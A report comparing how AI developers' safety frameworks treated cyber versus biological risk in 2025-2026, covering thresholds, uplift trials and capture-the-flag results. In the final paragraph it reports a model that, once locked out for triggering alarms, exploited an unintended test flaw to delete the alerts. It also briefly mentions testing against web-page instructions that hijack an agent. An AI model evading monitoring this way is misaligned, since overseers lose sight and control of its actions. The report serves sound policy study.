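# Why AI developers treated cyber risk less cautiously than biological risk

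## How developers decide when a model needs stronger protections

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's policy stating in advance how capable a model must become before it gets stricter protections. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted the first such policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve such policies, including those of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The companies wrote these policies voluntarily, but lawmakers have begun to rely on them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note that California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework.

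Most frameworks focus on a few possible catastrophes, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, which are usually grouped with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons under the abbreviation CBRN. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI switched on stronger protections against biological weapons before they had established that their models were dangerous. Neither company did the same for cyberattacks. Whether that difference was reasonable depends partly on what the companies had promised to do and how they tested their models.

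### From a threat model to a set of protections

Developers start with a threat model, an account of how somebody could use an AI system to cause a disaster. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three companies belong, advises them to describe the attacker, the techniques and stages of the attack, and how much damage it would do. Developers then look for bottlenecks, the hard steps where help from a model would matter most. They call that help uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have.

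A developer's threat model shapes the protections it builds. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the route to a CBRN weapon as long, demanding in both knowledge and skill, and likely to fail at one or more difficult steps. Anthropic concluded that a model would contribute most by helping over a long period and many exchanges, so it designed its protections against that kind of help. It was less concerned about a user extracting one commonly available fact.

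Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), issued on 15 April, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five conditions. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", meaning that nobody could have achieved the same result with existing tools (OpenAI suggests those of 2021 as the comparison), and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement met these conditions. It had therefore accepted, on paper, that AI-enabled cyberattacks could meet all five.

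OpenAI defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could still qualify if it did enough economic damage. OpenAI deliberately set this threshold high and leaves lesser harms to its ordinary safety work. But the definition doesn't include a probability, which is a weakness across the industry. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies they assessed below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept.

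The company uses its threat model to set a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which it says, in advance and in writing, that stronger protections are required. A developer could instead limit risk directly, but the chance of a mass-casualty attack is hard to estimate reliably. Or it could limit the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to what the model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* presents capability thresholds as the workable compromise between limiting risk and limiting computing power.

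Developers next test how much a determined attacker could get out of the model. To find out, Anthropic and OpenAI test versions that seldom or never refuse, and they give them tools. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers, and for each test it sets in advance a score that would indicate possible danger. It can follow up with slower work, such as expert probing or laboratory studies. It treats any single result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to draw them out. Google DeepMind designs its tests to give early warning. It calls its danger level a critical capability level and sets a lower score, the alert threshold, to flag a model that may reach that level before the next round of testing.

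All three companies use judgment as well as scores to decide whether a model needs stronger protections. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and the board may reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then share the decision with the board. When a Google DeepMind model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the danger level and draw up a response plan.

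Developers therefore use a good deal of judgement, and outsiders can predict their decisions only loosely. Stelling and colleagues found that the twelve frameworks qualify the most important actions with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". They also graded the frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores matter less here than the wording, and they cover written commitments, which may differ from what a company does in practice.

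If the company decides that a model has reached a threshold, it applies two kinds of protection. The first guards against misuse by the model's users. It includes training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring accounts, and running real-time classifiers, which are separate models that check requests and answers and block those in a forbidden category. The second guards against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A policy about weapons covers theft because anyone who copied the weights could run the model without the developer's filters.

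Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version effective 14 May, groups these protections into AI Safety Levels. Until that month, every Anthropic model ran under ASL-2. The stronger protections of ASL-3 must withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the model's weights against criminal gangs, terrorist groups and most other attackers less capable than a state programme that specifically targets Anthropic. OpenAI has two capability levels, High and Critical. High requires safeguards before release, and Critical, the higher level, also requires them during development. OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards would be sufficient for Critical, so it pledged to halt further development at that level until it had.

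### The thresholds in force in mid-2025

The last framework covered here is Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). The 4 February version applied until September 2025, according to the version history in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter post on a later revision. The table summarizes what each company had written down by mid-2025.

| Developer | Biology | Cyber |
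|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | **CBRN-3:** significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. Requires ASL-3.<br>**CBRN-4:** substantially improves the weapons work of a moderately resourced state. | No threshold. Cyber operations sit on a list for continuing assessment. |
| OpenAI | **High:** gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat.<br>**Critical:** enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle without a human. | **High:** removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws.<br>**Critical:** without human help, develops working attacks on previously unknown flaws (zero-days) across many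 hardened critical systems, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal. |
| Google DeepMind | **CBRN uplift 1:** significantly assists a poorly resourced actor with dual-use science, substantially raising the actor's ability to cause mass casualties. | **Cyber autonomy 1:** drastically cuts the cost of complete attacks on weakly defended organisations.<br>**Cyber uplift 1:** cuts the resources needed for high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. |

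In biology, the three companies set nearly the same threshold, a model that could help someone without the usual expertise make a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum found slight variations on this "non-expert uplift" threshold in the frameworks of six member companies and called it an emerging consensus. The cyber definitions have less in common. They mostly measure labour and cost, because people who can break into computers already exist and the companies worry that a model would let them do it more cheaply or more often. They also start at different points. Google DeepMind's lower cyber threshold covers attacks on organisations with weak security, while OpenAI's High threshold begins with reasonably hardened targets, though a model can also qualify by finding and exploiting flaws automatically.

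Uplift also depends on what the model is compared with. For biology, Anthropic compares its models with the online resources available in 2023, and OpenAI with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind measures CBRN uplift against a world without generative AI, but cyber uplift against the AI technology and tools of 2024. Help that an attacker could already get from a 2024 chatbot therefore counts towards Google DeepMind's biological threshold but not towards its cyber uplift threshold.

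The biological thresholds are imprecise because every definition depends on a word such as "significant" or "meaningful". The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers must judge for themselves what the word covers. It also cautions that good information may not be enough to make a weapon, since an attacker still needs a laboratory and materials.

The protections attached to the thresholds were sometimes as strict for cyber as for biology, or stricter. Google DeepMind recommended the same level of security against theft for all three of its thresholds in the table. OpenAI required safeguards against misuse and theft at High in both fields, but at High in cyber it also required safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully during large-scale internal use.

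### Ruling out, ruling in and acting on doubt

Companies publish a system card with a new model to report how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 distinguishes two kinds of test. A rule-out test is meant to show that a model is safely below a threshold. If the model does badly, the testers can conclude with some confidence that it lacks the dangerous ability, but if it does well, they have learned only that they cannot dismiss the danger. A rule-in test is meant to show that the model has crossed the threshold. It applies a stricter standard, requiring consistent success on tasks that would indicate real danger. It also typically involves a trial with human participants, which makes it slower and harder to run.

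For one set of virology tasks, Anthropic fixed a rule-out score and a rule-in score before judging the results. A model below 50% was safely under the ASL-3 threshold on that evaluation, a model above 80% had met the rule-in mark, and a model in between needed further evaluation. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, so as models improve, they pass the easier tests first, and for a while nobody can say whether they are dangerous. Anthropic had warned in its policy that this period might be substantial.

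Developers have to decide how to treat a model while it is unclear whether it has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's policy commits the company to act as though a model has crossed a threshold unless it can show that the model is sufficiently far below it. OpenAI promised to start work on safeguards once a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding, but it set no comparable default for cases of doubt. Its Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence as a whole.

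Precautionary activation means applying the protections of a higher level without having established whether the model has reached it. Anthropic activated ASL-3 early because it wanted the protections ready before it needed them and expected to improve them through use. It kept the option of returning to ASL-2 if further testing showed that the weaker protections were enough. Acting early has drawbacks, since classifiers sometimes block legitimate requests and take extra computing power to run. A rule like Anthropic's also works only where a threshold exists, so without a cyber threshold, Anthropic was not obliged to rule out any cyber capability.

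### What happened in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the CBRN-3 threshold. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. It was the first OpenAI launch treated that way, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT agent* system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and Fortune (2025) reported the same admission from Keren Gu, a safety researcher there. OpenAI made the same choice in its *GPT-5* system card, in almost the same words. Neither company took an equivalent step for cyber that year. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold to trigger, while OpenAI's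 framework did have one, so the difference at OpenAI came from how the company applied its framework.

People who defend treating cyber risk less cautiously than biological risk commonly give four reasons. First, defenders can use the same cyber capability to find and repair flaws, so restricting it weakens security. Second, they argue that a single cyberattack does limited damage compared with a pandemic. Third, attackers already have effective tools and may gain little from a model. Fourth, much security work serves both protection and attack, which makes it hard for a model to refuse one without refusing the other. Critics respond that the companies applied different standards of evidence, because they waited for proof of cyber risk but acted on biological risk while it was still uncertain.

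## Claude Opus 4, May 2025: biology protected on doubt, cyber given no threshold

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 for biological and cyber risk before releasing it in May 2025, and published both sets of results in one system card. It placed the model under ASL-3 because of biological risk but added no comparable protections for cyber risk. The card makes a good test case because the company, the model and the month were the same for both risks, while the rule Anthropic had set itself and the evidence it collected differed.

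### What the policy required for each risk

Anthropic's policy puts the burden of proof on the company when the risk is biological. To keep a new model under ASL-2, Anthropic must make a four-part case that the model is unlikely to reach the CBRN-3 threshold. It must identify the most likely and most damaging ways to misuse the model. Its tests must give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills. Researchers with the resources of a realistic attacker must try and fail to draw out those skills from a version without safety training. The company must also forecast how far the scores will rise before the next full round of testing. If Anthropic can't make this case, it must apply ASL-3 and check whether the model also needs ASL-4.

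In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its prespecified tests with this broader argument, in which no single score is decisive. It did so because fixed tests could miss new dangers or be stricter than the real danger warranted, and its most accurate tests kept changing. The change left more room for judgement, which mattered a good deal with Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic accepted no such burden for cyber. It listed "Cyber Operations" for continuing assessment and defined it as the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. Its examples were finding new chains of zero-days, developing complex malware, and running large intrusions that are hard to detect. Anthropic promised to consult experts and to consider restricting access to models with these abilities or releasing them in stages. It also promised to test for the abilities, but its policy allowed it to do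 so either before or after releasing a model.

Anthropic explained that the right cyber threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. This reason is weaker than it appears, because the company had a similar problem in biology. In a footnote to the detailed definition of CBRN-3, it admits that it is "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold", so it kept a confidential list of CBRN capabilities that would lead it to strengthen protections. Its three examples of dangerous cyber operations could have started a similar list, but Anthropic attached no consequences to them.

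Anthropic also wrote in the policy that a model at CBRN-3 could greatly increase the number of people able to cause this kind of damage, with "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". For cyber, it wrote that a higher standard might prove unnecessary, for example because defenders could use similar capabilities.

Each remark is reasonable on its own, and defenders may well gain more from AI in cyber than in biology. But Anthropic handled missing evidence differently in the two cases. It treated the lack of a good reason to expect better defences in biology as grounds for ASL-3, but treated the possibility that evidence of better defences would emerge later in cyber as grounds for waiting. Anthropic didn't say how large the defensive benefit would have to be, or by when it would need to see it. It did accept that cyber might still need ASL-3, and the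 policy didn't claim that the risk was low.

### The biology results

Anthropic's detailed definition of CBRN-3 assumes an attacker with funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start. The test closest to this situation was a planning trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

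The internet-only group scored 25% on average, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic divided the second figure by the first to get an uplift of 2.53 times. It had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Every participant in both groups made at least one critical error.

The long-form virology tasks tested how well the model could work as an agent, using tools over many steps. Anthropic built them with Deloitte and two biosecurity organisations, SecureBio and Signature Science. Claude Opus 4 scored 83% on the first task, above the 80% rule-in mark, and 72% on the second, in the middle zone. The model had five attempts at each task, so the scores reflect its best performance.

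The table shows the main results alongside those of Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic released at the same time under ASL-2.

| Test | Mark | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | 2.8 times or less acceptable, 5 times or more significant | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
| Virology task 1 | Below 50% safely under, above 80% rule-in | 55% | 83% |
| Virology task 2 | Below 50% safely under, above 80% rule-in | 63.5% | 72% |
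| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Matches or beats experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |

On the knowledge questions, by contrast, Claude Opus 4 beat the experts on only 17 of 33, far short of the mark and one fewer than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic put limited trust in this result because the human graders' scores varied. SecureBio had designed a multiple-choice virology test to be hard for specialists, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the expert average of 22.1%, so the test could no longer rule anything out.

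Deloitte's biosecurity staff also spent three days questioning the models as an attacker might. Anthropic set no pass mark for this exercise and asked for a written judgement on whether releasing the model without ASL-3 would meaningfully increase risk. The experts reported substantially increased risk in certain parts of the route to a weapon, but found that Claude Opus 4 still made critical errors, serious enough to stop many attackers from succeeding. Several outside testers told Anthropic that the model behaved qualitatively differently from any they had tried before.

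### Why a result below the mark still led to ASL-3

The uplift in the planning trial was 2.53, below the 2.8 mark, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out ASL-3, and the arithmetic supports that judgment. With a control score of 25%, an uplift of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70%. The Claude Opus 4 group averaged 63%, with a reported margin of plus or minus 13 percentage points. At the top of that margin, 76%, the uplift would have been about 3.0. The control group's score had a margin of the same size, which makes the ratio even less certain. With so few people in each group, a few better or worse plans could have moved the uplift above 2.8.

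The policy also required Anthropic to consider everything it knew about the model, including where its abilities were heading. The same trial, graded with an updated rubric, gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 an uplift of 1.53, so one model generation had taken the figure most of the way to 2.8. The first virology score was above the rule-in mark, and the Deloitte experts were more worried than before. Anthropic could still have argued that the model was safe, but only by relying on the knowledge questions, which were its least reliable test, and on critical errors that a slightly better model might not make.

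A good objection to using the trial as evidence is that writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. Anthropic acknowledged that text-based trials are much weaker proxies for a real attack, but kept roughly the same uplift thresholds to be conservative.

Outsiders can't tell where those marks came from. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out that five times a baseline of 25% would be 125%. If scores could not exceed 100%, no group could have reached the level Anthropic called significant, but Anthropic didn't publish the range of possible scores. It also gave an alternative mark, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining the term. If that means the gap between the two groups' scores, it would have required a score of 105%. The upper mark may therefore have been impossible to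 reach in this trial, though the decision depended on the lower one.

Ho and Berg concluded that the existing tests give no strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons. The tests provide little information about hands-on skill, and less about how an attacker would get into a suitable laboratory. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3, because the tests made the danger plausible and could not rule it out. Their reasoning closely follows Anthropic's own rule. Someone who thinks a company should restrict a model only after showing that it is dangerous would reach the opposite conclusion from the same results.

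Even in biology, Anthropic had some freedom to decide how much doubt justified ASL-3. It released Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 although both of the model's virology scores fell in the middle zone. The company relied on the lower uplift in the planning trial and on Deloitte's view that the model was similar to Claude Sonnet 3.7. However, the trial used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the one released. Anthropic planned more testing but didn't expect it to change the decision.

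### A provisional decision, and a narrow one

The scores were probably not the only reason for the decision. Anthropic said in its report on the new protections that it had decided after the launch of Claude Sonnet 3.7 to protect its next most advanced model, whether or not it had established the need by then. The company therefore already planned to use ASL-3 when the results for Claude Opus 4 came in, and it had no good reason to abandon the plan after seeing them.

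Anthropic was open about how little it had established, calling the move "a precautionary, provisional action" in the system card. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic was not claiming to know that the model was risky, only that "it's close enough that we can't rule it out" (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

Kaplan also justified this treatment by saying that most other things a terrorist could do might kill 10 or 100 people, while COVID had killed millions. In September, Anthropic gave a fuller explanation in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). It acknowledged that general-purpose models raise many other security threats, including cyberattacks, but gave two reasons for its special concern about biology. A virus can spread far beyond the original target, and cheaper DNA synthesis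 and laboratory equipment have removed some of the practical obstacles that used to protect people. The first reason concerns the size of the harm and the second its likelihood, and neither depends on how well a particular model does in tests.

Anthropic had not yet settled whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3. It described a 2024 laboratory trial in which eight people did basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The trial showed no uplift from the model. Everyone did surprisingly well, which suggests that practical skill may be less of a barrier than sceptics believe, but the procedures were simple and the group was tiny. Anthropic was helping to pay for a larger study with the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit.

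The new real-time classifiers that Anthropic switched on under ASL-3 covered only biological weapons at first, and Anthropic stated that its ASL-3 measures against misuse were not meant to address problems unrelated to CBRN. Requests for help with a cyberattack were handled by the model's ordinary safety training and Anthropic's general monitoring. In one set of tests, Anthropic sent the model tens of thousands of prompts that broke its usage rules, including requests about biological weapons and cyberattacks. When it repeated the biology prompts with the ASL-3 protections on, the protections blocked every harmful answer.

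The other half of ASL-3, the measures against theft, protects the whole model, so it also makes it harder for a criminal group to steal Claude Opus 4 and use it for hacking. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. But it had narrowed the standard on 14 May, when its policy stopped requiring ASL-3 to protect the weights against sophisticated insiders, meaning staff who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights.

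### The cyber results

Anthropic's policy set no formal cyber threshold at any safety level, but the company used the ASL labels in the card to describe cyber capabilities that would worry it. "ASL-3" meant capabilities that could substantially help unsophisticated attackers or let elite attackers operate on a larger scale. "ASL-4" meant capabilities that could substantially help sophisticated state attackers, or let a state with few resources operate like one of the best hacking groups. These descriptions were close to thresholds, but Anthropic did not say what protections would follow if a model met them.

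It described two ways in which an ASL-3 model could lead to disaster. In one, the model helps weak groups attack poorly defended targets, or helps strong groups run many operations in parallel, using known kinds of attack that can do catastrophic economic damage. In the other, unskilled criminals automate small attacks and carry out far more of them, adding to losses that Anthropic already estimated at $100 billion or more a year.

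Anthropic tested for these abilities mainly with capture-the-flag challenges. It designed some with outside experts and took others from Cybench, a public collection drawn from four competitions. The model had a code editor, a command line and standard security testing tools. Anthropic graded each challenge by difficulty. As a rough guide, an easy one would take a person less than an hour and a half, a medium one up to four hours, and a hard one much longer. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4. The last row totals the five categories for which Anthropic published scores.

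| Type of challenge | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 11 of 11 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 12 of 15 |
| Cryptography | 4 of 7 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 9 | 8 of 22 |
| Insecure software on a remote server | 4 of 5 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 5 of 9 |
| Reverse engineering | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 4 of 8 |
| Networks of several machines | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | none set | 2 of 4 |
| Total | 23 of 29 | 5 of 15 | 3 of 14 | 31 of 58 |

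Anthropic gave the model 30 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if at least one succeeded. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a challenge on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in 30 is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>30</sup>. A model that succeeds on only one attempt in twenty would therefore be counted as solving the challenge about 79% of the time. The results overstate how reliably the model could carry out an attack. Failures are more informative, though, because a model that fails 30 times in a row probably lacks the skill.

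On Cybench, Claude Opus 4 solved 22 of the 39 challenges that Anthropic ran, many of which also count towards the table. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had solved about a third of Cybench within five attempts, up from about 5% for the company's best model a year earlier. Those results can't be compared directly with Claude Opus 4's because the number of attempts differed, but these abilities had clearly been improving fast.

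Anthropic considered the network challenges the best indicators of catastrophic risk because they most resemble a real operation. The attacker has to explore an unfamiliar network, break into one machine and move on to others. Claude Opus 4 solved two of the four, and according to the card this was the first time a Claude model had solved one without help. Anthropic also tested the model on three simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, giving it attack software developed with Carnegie Mellon University to help it coordinate its steps. Anthropic called these its most realistic tests. It gave no scores and reported only that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on all three.

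Anthropic concluded that neither of the new models showed catastrophically risky cyber capabilities. It described the improvement as consistent with better coding and long-term reasoning, and it expected further improvement in future models. American and British government institutes also tested Claude Opus 4 for cyber risk before release, but the card doesn't include their findings.

### Applying the biology rule to cyber

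To apply its biology rule to the cyber results, Anthropic would first have needed a cyber threshold as detailed as CBRN-3. It could have started from its own description of ASL-3, then specified which attackers it meant, how many more attacks or how much more damage would count as substantial, and which existing tools it was comparing the model with. It would also have needed matching protections, such as classifiers for cyber requests or the restricted access that its policy already mentioned.

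A cyber threshold would have needed pass marks, and the choice of marks could easily have decided the outcome. For example, under the virology marks of 50% and 80%, which there is no particular reason to apply to cyber, Claude Opus 4 would fall in the middle zone, because it solved 31 of the 58 challenges (53%). Without the easy challenges, it solved 8 of 29 (28%), which would put it well below the lower mark. A tester could defend either method, since the easy challenges better measure help for beginners and the harder ones better measure help for experts. Without a mark fixed beforehand, nobody outside Anthropic can know what score would have changed the company's verdict. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* makes this complaint about the industry generally, arguing that companies seldom explain why strong results indicate safety in either field.

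The tests gave fairly good grounds for ruling out the most advanced danger. Claude Opus 4 solved only 3 of 14 hard challenges with 30 attempts at each, and it solved none of the hard ones involving web applications or insecure software on a remote server. A model with that record is unlikely to turn a minor state into a leading cyber power. Anthropic also pointed out that real targets are harder than most challenges because their software is more complex, changes quickly and resists repeated attempts to break in.

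Ruling out a surge of small attacks would have been much harder. Claude Opus 4 solved all 11 easy web challenges. Anthropic itself observed that attackers can rehearse web attacks privately and lose little by failing, so even a moderately successful model could really help them, particularly novices. Anthropic classed the web challenges as tests of lesser harms such as ransomware, but one of the two routes to disaster it described was large numbers of lesser attacks, so the results are relevant to that danger too.

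The most serious gap was that Anthropic reported no cyber equivalent of the planning trial. Both of its ASL-3 scenarios depend on how much the model helps human attackers, but the challenges measured what the model could do on its own. A trial could have given beginners a realistic task on a practice network, half of them with the model and half with ordinary tools. It would have been easier to make realistic than the biological trial, because participants could have carried out the attack instead of only planning it. The policy's requirement for a forecast would have created a further difficulty, because Anthropic expected the scores to keep rising.

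Applying the biology rule to cyber might not have led to ASL-3 protections. Anthropic cleared Claude Sonnet 4 in biology despite two scores in the middle zone, and it might have argued similarly for cyber, citing Opus 4's weak results on medium and hard challenges. That argument would have been convincing for attacks by states but much less so for small attacks by unskilled criminals. To address those smaller attacks, Anthropic would have had to run a trial with human participants or turn on cyber protections while still in doubt, as it did for biology.

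## OpenAI, July 2025 to September 2026: from High in biology to Critical in cyber

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had a cyber threshold in 2025, with the same two levels as for biology, High and Critical. In July 2025 OpenAI rated a model High in biology but below High in cyber. Less than fourteen months later, it rated another model Critical in cyber and only High in biology. The table gives the main steps.

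| Date | Model | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, as a precaution | Below High |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | High, as a precaution | Below High |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | High | Below High |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High | High, as a precaution |
| 1 September 2026, released 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | High, as a precaution | Critical |

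### ChatGPT agent: a precaution in biology alone

OpenAI built ChatGPT agent from the same family of models as o3, a reasoning model it released in April 2025, and gave it a web browser and a command line. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes seven kinds of biology evaluation, three of which relied on outside experts, and two kinds of cyber evaluation, neither of which did.

The written biology tests gave mixed results. On 108 questions about correcting mistakes in published laboratory protocols, ChatGPT agent scored higher than OpenAI's earlier models but below the 42% median of 19 scientists with PhDs and laboratory experience. On a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people seldom write down, it scored above an expert at the 80th percentile (63%) but below the experts' consensus score (80%). It also beat the human average of 40% on 350 virology problems,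 but so did every other model in the comparison, including the older GPT-4o.

The outside experts found more to worry about. Eight people from SecureBio judged the agent roughly level with o3, except on tasks that required finding and combining many sources, where they saw some new abilities that they thought would be particularly useful to an attacker. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard questions of that sort, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which probably exaggerates the gap, but its virologists noticed the same strength when they questioned the agent freely.

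Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with a version trained not to refuse. They saw substantial potential for it to help users, especially graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They thought an undergraduate would still need practical skills and critical judgement. They also found errors that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars.

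OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices, but the company's strongest evidence was about people who weren't novices. It acted anyway, explaining that its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High and that several small improvements could together push a model over the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle gradual progress, because a company that compares each model only with the last may never see a step large enough to justify acting. It also leaves the company a lot of discretion, since outsiders can't tell how many small improvements are enough to cross the threshold.

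For cyber, OpenAI gave the agent more than 100 capture-the-flag challenges at high-school, university and professional level. With 12 attempts at each, it did slightly better than o3 and the smaller o4-mini on the university challenges and slightly worse on the rest. OpenAI also had it attack two simulated networks, one modelled on a small online shop and a simpler one with two machines. The agent failed on both, first unaided and then with a rough plan of the attack from OpenAI. It succeeded only when OpenAI also supplied part of the code.

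The only reason OpenAI gave for keeping the model below High in cyber was that its test scores were about the same as those of o3, which was also below High. OpenAI did not argue in the card that defenders needed the capability or that a cyberattack would do limited damage, though both arguments are common in the wider debate.

The scores support treating the two risks differently in July 2025. In biology, experts saw a real improvement in a model already close to the threshold. In cyber, OpenAI saw no improvement, and the model couldn't break into a network designed to be easy.

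But the cyber tests were less thorough than the biology tests. OpenAI focused on results with web browsing switched off, so that models could not look up published solutions to the challenges. That was a reasonable precaution against inflated scores, but browsing produced most of the agent's improvement in biology, and a real attacker would have it. OpenAI also brought in outside testers to examine biological misuse and hidden instructions in web pages that might hijack the agent. It reported no similar testing of how much the agent could help a human hacker.

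OpenAI made the same two choices for GPT-5 the following month, though it added more simulated networks to its cyber tests. It later explained that every model up to then had fallen short on at least one of its cyber evaluations.

### Cyber scores from August to December 2025

OpenAI's cyber scores then rose quickly. GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*. The newer model specialized in programming, and OpenAI had trained it to condense its earlier work so that it could stay on one task for far longer than previous models. It also passed both of the simulated network tests that ChatGPT agent had failed in July.

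Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that this ability to keep working was the main reason for concern, because it makes brute-force attacks practical. He added that "in any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily." His point applies to automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets, which are one half of OpenAI's High threshold. It applies less to the other half, automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws, because an attacker can do much of that work on a private copy of the software that no defender monitors.

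OpenAI called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max "very capable" in cyber but classified it below High. In December the company said it would plan and evaluate "as though each new model could reach" High. The policy changed how OpenAI prepared for new models, but it did not change how they were classified, and GPT-5.2-Codex, the next programming model, also stayed below High.

OpenAI wasn't obviously slower to act on cyber than on biology once the scores began to rise. It released o3 in April 2025 without High protections, although it later described its models of that period as already on the cusp of High in biology. It warned in June that biological capabilities were approaching High and raised the level in July. In cyber, it had a very capable model in November, gave its warning in December and raised the level in February 2026. Each time, about three months separated the model near the threshold from the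 first model treated as High. OpenAI did, however, ask for stronger evidence in cyber than in biology, where being close to the threshold had been enough.

### GPT-5.3-Codex: the same precaution, 203 days later

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High in cyber, 203 days after first treating a model as High in biology. In July 2025, it wrote about biology that "we have chosen to take a precautionary approach" despite lacking definitive evidence. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI again lacks definitive evidence and is "taking a precautionary approach because we cannot rule out the possibility" that the model reaches High.

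The February wording is more explicit about the burden of proof. In July OpenAI had justified its decision by pointing to gradual improvement, but in February it applied something close to Anthropic's biology rule. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less guarded, calling GPT-5.3-Codex the first model "that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

To decide whether a model was High in cyber, OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced and useful ways to exploit software, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to cause large-scale damage or avoid detection. It chose one test for each skill and set pass marks, which it called canary thresholds. A model had to meet all of them to be rated High, but OpenAI did not consider meeting them sufficient.

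GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. On professional capture-the-flag challenges it did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex. On CVE-Bench, a public collection of real flaws in web applications, it scored 90%, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. It improved most clearly on the simulated networks, where it passed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8. OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. In one scenario the model set off enough alarms to be locked out, then found a weakness that OpenAI had left in the test by mistake and used it to delete the alerts.

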